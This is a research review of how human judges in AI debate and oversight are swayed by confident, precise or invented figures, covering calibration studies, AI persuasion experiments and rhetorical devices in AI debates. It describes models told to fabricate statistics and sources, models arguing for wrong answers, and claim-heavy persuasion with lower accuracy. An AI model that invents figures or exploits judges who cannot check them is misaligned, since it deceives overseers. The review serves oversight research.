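An honest advisor who isn't sure of a figure can give a range, as debater B does with "between 20% and 30%". In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked people to rank estimates that differed in width. Their *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) gives one of the items, the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw the estimates "140–150" and "50–300" and learned that the correct number was 159. 90% chose 140–150 as the better estimate, although only 50–300 contained the answer.

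Yaniv and Foster's explanation is that people want estimates to be informative as well as accurate, and will give up some of one for the other. They measure accuracy by comparing the error with the precision that the speaker claimed:

normalised error = (t − m) / g

Here t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. The narrow range has a normalised error of (159 − 145) / 10 = 1.4, and the wide one (159 − 175) / 250 = −0.06. The wide range is far more accurate by this measure, but it gives almost no information about the size of the United Nations. The majority's choice is also partly justified, because the midpoint of the narrow range was 14 countries off and that of the wide range 16. Anyone who needed a single number did slightly better with the narrow range, even though it did not contain the true value.

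This tolerance has limits. If debater A claims "37% to 38%" and the truth is 26%, the normalised error is −11.5, against 0.1 for B's range, and a listener who knows the truth should think much less of A. But Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners reward an informative estimate as soon as they hear it, and can reward accuracy only once the answer is available. A judge in an AI debate has to give a verdict without knowing the answer, and may never learn it.

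Speakers seem to cater to this preference. In the 1997 paper, 43 people gave ranges for 42 general-knowledge quantities, each wide enough that they were 95% sure it contained the answer. The ranges contained the answer 43% of the time, and the typical participant would have had to make them 17 times wider to reach 95%. Each person's ranges still tended to be wider where their errors were larger, with an average correlation of 0.76. A listener could therefore infer from a narrow range that the error was probably small for that speaker, but not that the range contained the answer.

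Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who know little about a question often give an answer precise enough to be useful even though they aren't confident in it. When they were allowed to answer "don't know," they could avoid choosing between precision and confidence. Debaters who are assigned a side to defend don't have that option.

### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisors. Each advisor judged how likely each of a series of stocks was to rise (24 stocks, according to Wake Forest University's announcement of the work). One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor.

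An invented example shows how that preference can mislead people. Suppose both advisors call the direction correctly for 18 of the 24 stocks, but the moderate one always claims 75% confidence and the extreme one 95%. Under the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used to score their debate judges, where zero is perfect, the moderate advisor averages −0.81 per stock and the extreme one −1.14. The extreme advisor scores worse, despite being right equally often, because the rule penalizes mistakes more heavily when they are made with more confidence.

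Price and Stone found that an advisor's confidence led students to believe the advisor knew more and had made more correct calls. They named this inference the confidence heuristic.

Careful thinkers may also be swayed by overconfidence. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoy effortful thinking leaned more towards the overconfident advisor. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers instead saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. The two studies measured different traits and used different tasks, so choosing thoughtful people as judges is not yet a reliable remedy.

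### When people learn that a confident advisor was wrong

Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008) gave people hypothetical eyewitness testimony and found that an error damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than a hesitant one's. Sah, Moore and MacCoun suspected that these results differed from Price and Stone's because of how easily people could check the speaker's record. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), they ran two experiments in which they controlled confidence and accuracy separately.

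In the first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and could revise their estimates after hearing from an advisor who had seen the whole body. Confident advisors said they were about 95% sure that the weight was in a particular ten-pound range, and unconfident ones about 30%. Each advisor was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five, and participants saw the true weight each time. Participants rated confident advisors as more credible than unconfident ones when the advisors were accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but less credible when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84).

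The second experiment, with 377 people, varied the feedback about the advisor. One group learned after each photograph how far off the advisor had been, a second group never learned, and a third could give up a lottery ticket to find out. A perfect estimate earned two tickets. The table gives the average weight of advice.

| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor | Did accuracy matter? |
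|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | Yes: 0.82 if accurate, 0.53 if not |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | No: 0.77 if accurate, 0.79 if not |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | No clear difference |

When people got no feedback, they followed confident advisors almost completely, whether those advisors were right or wrong. This is the clearest evidence that people follow confident advice even when it is wrong, and the no-feedback condition is the one that most resembles AI oversight. When feedback was free, the gap between confident and unconfident advisors could easily be due to chance.

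When people could buy feedback, an advisor's confidence also discouraged them from checking. Only 35% of those with a confident advisor ever bought any, against 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confidence had a large effect on people who bought no feedback (0.83 against 0.42) and no effect on those who did, though the buyers chose to check and may have been more sceptical from the start.

Even with free feedback, people did not disregard a bad advisor. They gave a weight of 0.53 to an advisor who had been wrong every time, which is high, although the measure somewhat overstates it. Sah and colleagues ignored the direction of each change, so they also counted participants who moved away from the advice as persuaded.

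### Does admitting uncertainty cost an advisor influence?

An honest advisor who admits doubt may lose to a dishonest one who sounds confident, but *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found that this depends on how the advisor expresses the doubt. In 11 studies with 4,806 people, participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure". They did not mind advisors who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between advisors, they were more likely to pick one whose advice expressed uncertainty. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants disliked a "probably" from someone who otherwise appeared confident.

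Those studies measured what people thought of the advice, but Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured whether people acted on it, in 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 participants. In one version, people predicted the total points in an American football game and then saw a statistical model's best guess of 45. Half also read that the total had a 75% chance of being between 30 and 60. They then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their bonus. Adding the interval made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the model's prediction. The effect was small, but it was in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies.

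In one study, Gaertig and Simmons gave some participants random advice about baseball games. Adding an interval increased the appeal of this advice about as much as it increased the appeal of good advice, and the width of the interval made no difference. So debater A might seem more candid and gain a little by saying "37.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 44%", even if it invented the interval, which misses the true 26%.

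These results are consistent with the preference for narrow ranges, because the interval was added to an exact best guess and removed no information. B's "between 20% and 30%" includes no best guess and may fare worse. The subject could also matter. Rude (2023) predicted that experts would seem more credible if they gave single figures on questions with a knowable answer and ranges on matters of chance. Most of Gaertig and Simmons's questions were about future sports results, while a past fall in readmissions is knowable. However, their last study asked about the preferences of people who had already answered a survey, which were also knowable, and intervals still helped.

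### Words or percentages

Replacing numbers with words would remove false precision but could introduce another error. In 2022 Mislavsky and Gaertig found that people combine two forecasts differently depending on whether they are given as numbers or words. If two advisors each say 70%, people tend to average the forecasts and stay near 70%, but if both say "likely", people often conclude that the event is more than likely, as if counting votes.

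The correct response depends on whether the advisors used the same evidence. If two advisors both forecast 70% from the same evidence, the second forecast adds little and 70% is about right. If each had independent evidence, and the event was a toss-up beforehand, the two forecasts combine to about 84%. Strueder and Windschitl, in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people notice the difference. In their first study, 241 people judged a tennis pair's chances after hearing from two scouts, who had either both watched both players or watched one player each. People became more certain when the scouts had separate evidence, whether the forecasts were verbal or numerical. They also moved further towards certainty after verbal forecasts.

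This could matter when a judge hears from several AI reviewers or considers several points from one debater. Copies of one model that have read the same hospital records aren't independent, and a judge who counts three uses of "likely" as three pieces of evidence will be too sure.

### Advice from AI systems

People show the same weakness in recent experiments with language models. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Users overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read the model's default explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites this result as the motivation for its tests. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Length may thus have an effect like that of the "many statistics" version of A's claim.

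*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made participants more likely to submit the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. With an explanation and no sources, participants were correct 78.2% of the time when the model was right and 17.2% when it was wrong. Explanations also made them more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, much as confidence discouraged checking in the experiment by Sah and colleagues. Sources worked better, and *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises the same research as showing that sources people can verify reduce reliance on wrong answers and support reliance on right ones.

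Evidence on the model's certainty is more mixed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The AI may have been more certain on easier cases, which would explain some of that difference. Whether the AI was right made a smaller difference, 5.8 against 5.7. But when people answered questions with AI help in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

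*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reviews earlier work which found that showing users an honest confidence score brings their trust into line with the model's reliability but does not improve their decisions. If a well-calibrated model gives each of its answers a score of 80%, about a fifth of them will be wrong, but users cannot tell from the score which ones.

### Deferring to a model that usually knows more

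People who can't tell good answers from bad may defer to the model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that such deference explains some encouraging results in AI oversight research. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had reported that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone, apparently by cross-examining it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual multiple-choice questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They were most accurate when they sent none. This fits a strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

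Suppose a judge knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-option questions, and a model gets 75% of the whole set right. The judge would score 65% by guessing the rest, but 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5% by deferring to the model on them. That is higher than either would score alone, even though the judge has examined none of the model's arguments. If the questions get harder, so that the judge knows only 2% of the answers, and the model improves to 95%, the pair scores 95.1%. The judge then adds only 0.1 percentage points to the model's accuracy and would miss nearly all of its errors.

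The reanalysis can't prove that people follow precise, confident advice even when it is wrong. Longer conversations went with more mistakes, but hard questions probably lead to both. The relationship was also absent for questions about long stories, where participants lacked time to read the text and would rarely have known the answer themselves.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the preliminary one, 192 people discussed difficult two-option questions with a version of GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it were right 69% of the time. Others also saw the model's arguments for both answers, in a one-turn debate. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

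The main experiment gave people much more opportunity to check the advice. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they stated a probability, read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help test its answer. Those who received the research questions were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so people would have done as well by accepting every answer without any research.

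The participants' research had some value, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But on average they still became more confident in the wrong answers after trying to verify them. Their notes suggest this happened because several had looked for something that contradicted the answer, found nothing, and took that as support. The figure "37.4%" would easily pass this kind of check if the hospital records were unpublished, because an online search would find nothing against it.

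## Do statistics make AI models more persuasive, true or not?

AI models persuade people more when they make more factual claims, and false claims seem to work about as well as true ones. It is less clear whether the numbers in those claims matter, because the most direct test of invented statistics was too small to settle the question. Researchers in these experiments told the model to persuade people, so its role was closer to that of a debater or consultant than an advisor who just gives an estimate.

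### Invented statistics in a live argument

Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, had 33 people argue with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The researchers chose topics on which few people have firm views, such as whether to limit space tourism. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, defended their position against the model over three rounds, and then rated the statement again.

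The model argued in four ways. In the plain debate, it only tried to change the participant's mind. In the statistics version, it also had to support its case with realistic figures and sources, and was allowed to invent them if no real ones existed. In the personalised version, it was given the participant's age, gender, job, education, country and personality scores. The combined version used three AI agents that conferred in private: one suggested how to approach the participant, another produced statistics to suit, and a third wrote the reply. Participants also read two stand-alone arguments, one by a person and one by the model. Each participant went through all six conditions in random order, on different topics, for a total of 198 interactions.

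In one combined debate, about moderating social media, the statistics agent cited a survey by a "Digital Safety Institute". The survey had supposedly found that 62% of users thought moderation led to healthier discussion, with 2.3 times more engagement. The reply the participant saw still included the 62% figure, attributed to "a study".

The table shows how often people moved towards the side being argued and how far they moved on average. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

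| Condition | People who moved | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 42.7% (±17.1) | 0.78 (±0.46) |
| Debate with statistics | 43.5% (±16.9) | 0.82 (±0.45) |
| Personalised debate | 34.0% (±16.9) | 0.48 (±0.47) |
| Combined debate | 51.0% (±17.0) | 1.15 (±0.45) |
| Text written by a person | 32.1% (±16.3) | 0.83 (±0.46) |
| Text written by the model | 45.9% (±17.1) | 0.72 (±0.46) |

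The share of people who shifted their views was 0.8 percentage points higher with statistics, a difference of about a quarter of one person out of 33. The margins of error are so wide that the true effect could be large, zero or negative. If each person had taken part in only one condition, the study would have needed nearly 400 people per condition to reliably detect even a ten-point difference.

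The paper emphasises the gap between the combined debate (51.0%) and the human-written text (32.1%), a difference of about six people. If the two conditions are treated as separate groups, the 18.9-point gap has a margin of error of about 24 points, so it could be due to chance. The same people took part in both, which may make the comparison somewhat more precise. The human-written text was the weakest condition on this measure, but on the other measure it slightly outperformed the debate with statistics, partly because two of its readers shifted by five points.

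A larger trial with the same design still couldn't show what made the combined debate work, because that debate added statistics, personal information and private planning to the plain debate all at once. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this problem. To separate the three, they would have needed one version with planning but no statistics, and another with statistics and planning but no personal information. No version used only genuine figures, so the experiment also can't show whether it matters that a statistic is false. And because every condition included an argument, some of the change in opinion may just reflect people answering differently the second time.

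Timm and colleagues suggest that statistics alone had little effect because the model often cited irrelevant ones. For example, when someone wanted companies to be more open about their climate impact, the model cited the costs that companies would face. If that explanation is right, the result may understate the risk in debates about a quantity, such as how far hospital readmissions fell, because a figure like "37.4%" is bound to be relevant there.

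### More claims, lower accuracy

The evidence on the amount of information a model provides is much better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that argued for it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these people's final opinions and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

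The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight approaches. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and compared a sample of its counts with those of professional fact-checkers. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The facts approach also led to many more claims, with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o making more than 25 per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other approaches.

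The experiment doesn't prove that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion. The researchers randomised the approach rather than the number of claims, and an approach that produces more claims may also change the conversation in other ways. The average correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight approaches was 0.76, but the interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

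In fact-checking, again done mostly by an AI model, 81% of all claims were rated accurate. Accuracy was lower where models were most persuasive. With the facts approach, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other approaches. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell with the facts approach, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower.

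Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that, under the most persuasive combinations of model, approach and training, the model would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. In the average condition it made 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That works out to about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9, and 15.5 true claims instead of 4.7.

The falsehoods could be a by-product of making so many claims, or they could themselves be persuasive. To find out, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information. The model became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a more informative analysis of all the conditions, the researchers accounted for the total number of claims and found no sign that making more inaccurate ones made a model more persuasive.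 This is consistent with false claims being about as persuasive as true ones.

A checkable claim doesn't have to contain a number. "The treatment was tried in public hospitals" counts as one claim, and so does "readmissions fell by 37.4%". The study is therefore relevant to debater A's tactic of surrounding a figure with other details, such as the number of hospitals and patients. It doesn't show that exact figures persuade better than round ones, or that claims with numbers persuade better than claims without them.

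### Whether listeners notice false claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. One group was 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters.

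This advantage depended on how much text the models produced. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had been coached for the rematch. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone probably doesn't explain the advantage.

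Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With only 13 groups, the difference between those percentages is at most suggestive. Listeners' ratings are stronger evidence that accuracy made little difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether listeners thought the persuader had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

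The researchers offer several possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include something that appeals to a particular listener. Listeners might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If so, adding "across 64 hospitals and 11,820 patients, over 18 months" would help debater A even if the judge never considered what those details imply about the size of the fall.

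Among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the models' influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers little protection in AI oversight, where a judge usually gives a verdict as soon as the argument ends.

### Statistics against stories

Persuasion researchers have long compared statistics with stories about what happened to a particular person. In a 1997 meta-analysis, Allen and Preiss found that statistics were somewhat more persuasive. Zebregs and colleagues concluded in 2015 that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Freling and colleagues found in a 2020 meta-analysis that stories are more persuasive than statistics when people are emotionally involved, for example when their health is seriously threatened.

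The AI experiments mostly fit this pattern. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, the facts approach outperformed storytelling, among other approaches. In the 2026 experiments, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, though the persuaders had chosen their own methods. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuasion changed what people did, by letting them give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, which used concrete facts about what donations achieve, raised 14.7p more per person than professional canvassers did. This doesn't show that facts prompt more action than stories do, because no model tried to raise money with stories.

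Statistics seem to be more persuasive than anecdotes when people are forming a belief, as a judge does when deciding whether readmissions fell by more than 30%. Usually they should be, because the readmission rate among 11,820 patients is much better evidence about a treatment than one patient's recovery. But trusting statistics over anecdotes becomes a weakness when a debater can invent the statistics and the judge can't check them.

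### Changing an opinion and picking the true answer

Fact-checkers can assess whether a model's claims about a political issue such as rent control are accurate, but not whether the opinion a listener ends up with is right. A debate judge, by contrast, has to choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and may know enough to resist a persuasive argument for the wrong one.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured persuasion on questions of this kind. In their first experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions, including trivia and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person paid for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader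 to argue for the right or wrong answer, a setup very close to consultancy.

| Persuader | Quiz accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Quiz accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time, so Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it defended the truth, and lowered it more when it didn't. Averaging the two columns gives 70.2% for human persuaders and 68.8% for Claude. When a coin toss decided which side the persuader argued, people did no better overall than those who worked alone, even with Claude, the more persuasive advisor.

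DeepSeek v3 had a similar effect in a second experiment. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. DeepSeek misled people more often than the human persuaders had in the first experiment, but was not significantly better at leading them to the right answer. This comparison is less reliable because the two groups came from different experiments.

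Liu, Salvi and colleagues examined the wording of the chats to help explain Claude's roughly 8-point advantage over people. Claude hedged less than people did, using fewer words such as "maybe" and "probably", but hedging did not predict whether quiz takers went along with a persuader. The use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" did predict this, and Claude used them more often than people did. This difference statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's advantage. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers warn that such words may reflect some other feature of the model's writing. DeepSeek used them even more than Claude but was less persuasive. The analysis also covered length, reading difficulty and emotional tone, but not the use of figures.

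In the 2026 experiments on political persuasion, however, the newer models used fewer of these emphatic words than their human rivals, and adjusting for emphatic wording did not reduce the models' advantage. The models in those experiments were arguing about policy and had been told to provide information, so emphatic wording might still matter in short chats about quiz questions. But it is unlikely to explain why AI models are persuasive in general.

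Claude's advantage also faded. On the first question, people followed it about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, and the gap narrowed by about one point with each further question. The decline was clear when Claude defended wrong answers, at 1.6 points per question, but not statistically significant when it defended right ones. After participants had remained at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, the rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The rate for human persuaders barely fell in the same situation.

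People therefore seem to become warier of a model once they catch it defending something false, much as Sah and colleagues' participants lost faith in confident advisors who were wrong. But these quiz takers could catch Claude because they already knew some of the answers. A judge who knows much less than the debaters will have fewer chances to catch false claims, and may keep trusting a debater that has been wrong many times.

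### How readily models supply figures

Models can introduce statistics without being asked. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. Participants who relied heavily on the model used significantly more statistical arguments and expert opinion in their essays than those who wrote without it, who were more likely to draw on personal experience.

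The participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may already have been different kinds of writers. The study also covered only one topic, and an AI model classified the arguments. In a separate test, the researchers had three newer models revise 86 student essays from 2021. The revisions used more analytical language, which is consistent with the first result, but that measure is based on word choice and does not count statistics.

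A habit of using statistics is harmless if the model can recall the figures accurately. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that evaluates AI models, created a test of what models do when they lack a fact. It contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its main score penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. The company also takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly, reports the share on which it guessed instead of declining to answer, and calls this the "hallucination rate".

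Even leading models often guess. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer to 92% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and that the rate fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 59% in November.

These figures don't measure how often models invent statistics in an argument. The test asks for facts, gives the model no side to defend and doesn't penalize it for declining to answer. A debater assigned to defend "more than 30%" has to argue for it, and would probably lose by saying "I don't know the figure." A model that rarely guesses on the test might therefore still make up a number in a debate, especially if its training rewarded winning. Timm and colleagues found it easy to get GPT-4o-mini to produce realistic but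 false statistics, complete with sources.

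## Do rhetorical cues sway people who judge AI debates?

People who judge AI debates seem to favour a side that uses a rhetorical device. In the most direct experiment so far, Liu and colleagues gave 369 people one debate each about a detective story and asked them which side was accusing the real culprit. Verdicts shifted by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used one of four devices. None of the devices involved figures, so the experiment does not show whether numerical precision also sways judges.

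### Four devices in 68 debates

Liu and colleagues chose four short mysteries with published solutions, avoiding serious crimes. For each one, they paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers of a puzzle website had found most suspicious. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The culprit is a guest in pointed heels that dent the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a retired colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets.

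Two language models then argued over who did it. Each side gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The models could interpret the story's facts in their own favour but could not invent any. Judges read the debate but not the story, and earned an extra $0.50 for picking the right side.

For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 altered ones. In eight of the altered debates, the side accusing the culprit used a rhetorical device in its argument and rebuttal. In the other eight, the side accusing the rival did so.

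| Device | What the debater did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Made one fact from the opening the point of reference and kept returning to it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 74 |
| Fallacy | Relied on a type of faulty reasoning, such as misrepresenting the opponent's claim | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 76 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal, forensic or technical terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 75 |
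| Length | Added a second reason with its own supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 72 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | 297 |

Another 72 people judged the plain debates.

"Anchoring" here means early framing and doesn't involve numbers. The researchers told the debater to pick a fact from the opening, answer the opponent's evidence, and then argue that the chosen fact still mattered most. In their courtroom example, that fact was an inconsistency in an alibi. *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, an earlier plan for this kind of research by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, likewise describes anchoring as a tendency to emphasise the first information received. The result therefore isn't evidence that a figure like "37.4%" pulls a judge's estimate towards it.

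Of the four cues, jargon is the most like false precision, because both can make an ordinary claim sound rigorous without adding evidence. In the researchers' example, a witness's mistake about time becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency rather than a system-wide credibility failure". But jargon only redescribes a fact the judge has already heard, whereas a figure like "37.4%" adds a new claim that may be false.

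The length device had the largest estimated effect, but it is not purely rhetorical. It gave one side two reasons and the opponent only one, and a judge who finds two reasons more convincing isn't necessarily making a mistake. The other three devices still have an average effect of about 8 points.

### How strong is the evidence?

Judges chose side A, which always spoke first, 66.9% of the time when A used a rhetorical device and 49.7% of the time when B did. The 8.6-point shift is half of that 17.2-point gap. If the devices had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 1 in 500 experiments (p = 0.002).

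No single device had a statistically significant effect, and there was no sign that some worked better than others. But each device had only about 37 judges in each direction, so the test for each device had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the pooled one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any device is harmless.

Judges chose A in 70.8% of the plain debates, slightly more often than when A used a device. Compared with plain debates, devices helped B by about 21 points and did not help A. The researchers' model, which assumes that a device helps both sides equally on the log-odds scale, predicts that judges would choose A in only 61.0% of plain debates. The mismatch may be due to chance, since the 70.8% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. It could also mean that devices mainly help a side that would otherwise be losing.

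Liu and colleagues don't report separately how much the devices helped when the user was right and when the user was wrong, but their accuracy figures allow a rough check. If the devices had helped only one side, accuracy should have changed by about 8.6 points in the altered debates, rising if that side was correct and falling if it was wrong. Judges were right 51.4% of the time in plain debates and 51.5% in altered ones, which suggests that both sides benefited. But with only 72 judges of plain debates, the comparison could easily miss an 8.6-point change.

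An accuracy of 51% also means that judges did no better than chance after the debates. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, which used claims about science and technology, human judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, up from 41.3% before it. Judges who have little idea which side is right may be unusually easy to sway through presentation, so the same devices might matter less in debates that inform the judge better.

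Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect on AI models. Before recruiting any people, they showed each altered debate to six models and kept it only if the device moved at least one model's verdict towards the side using it and moved none the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. In the debates they kept, the models' verdicts were correct 78% of the time when the device supported the true accusation and 28% when it supported the false one. This shift of about 25 points is three times the human one, but the screening guaranteed that the models would shift.

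The screening may have increased the effect on people too. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to rhetorical devices that had already worked on a machine, and jargon or fallacies in general may have a smaller effect. The screened devices may still be more relevant to AI oversight, because training debaters to win would also favour whatever had worked on a judge before.

The text of the side without a device never changed, so that side could not point out a fallacy or put the jargon into plain words, as a real opponent could. The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so it can't show whether judges were less susceptible than they would have been with a single advisor. Because the researchers told the models which devices to use, the experiment doesn't show how often debaters would use them without instruction.

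### Who noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about biased debating, which the questionnaire defined as features of style or reasoning that might influence them. Among judges of the altered debates, 55% reported some bias, compared with 49% among judges of the plain debates, where the researchers had added none. Only 30% of judges of altered debates correctly identified the side with the device, and 11% identified the device itself.

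Judges who correctly identified which side used the rhetorical device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges (p = 0.014). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a device may lead people to discount the argument. But the judges chose a side before they were asked about bias, and deciding against a debater may have made them readier to call that debater biased. This would produce the same pattern even if nobody had noticed anything while reading.

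Noticing the device did not make judges more accurate, either. Judges who identified the side using it were right 52.3% of the time, and the others 51.2%. Discounting that side would help only when it was wrong, and it was right in half of the altered debates. Distrusting every exact figure would have the same problem, because some exact figures are correct.

Judges who said they were familiar with the rhetorical device in their debate chose the side that used it as often as judges who weren't, so familiarity offered no clear protection. Judges who gave their verdict one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Confident judges were also slightly more likely to have chosen the side with the device, though this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048).

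Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of that difference comes from the necklace story, in which dents in the carpet reveal the culprit. There, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. In a story about a missing quarterback, those who relied on physical evidence were right less often than the others (63% compared with 76%). Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges from the devices, as those who did so chose the side with the device 69% of the time. These results don't yet show that a checklist directing judges towards physical evidence would help.

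### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. In plain debates the difference was larger, 75% against 32%. If these figures are taken at face value, speaking first helped more than any of the rhetorical devices.

This result is less reliable than it looks because the researchers never reversed the speaking order within a story. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the briefcase and trophy stories. The comparison is therefore between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% for the quarterback story to 29% for the briefcase story.

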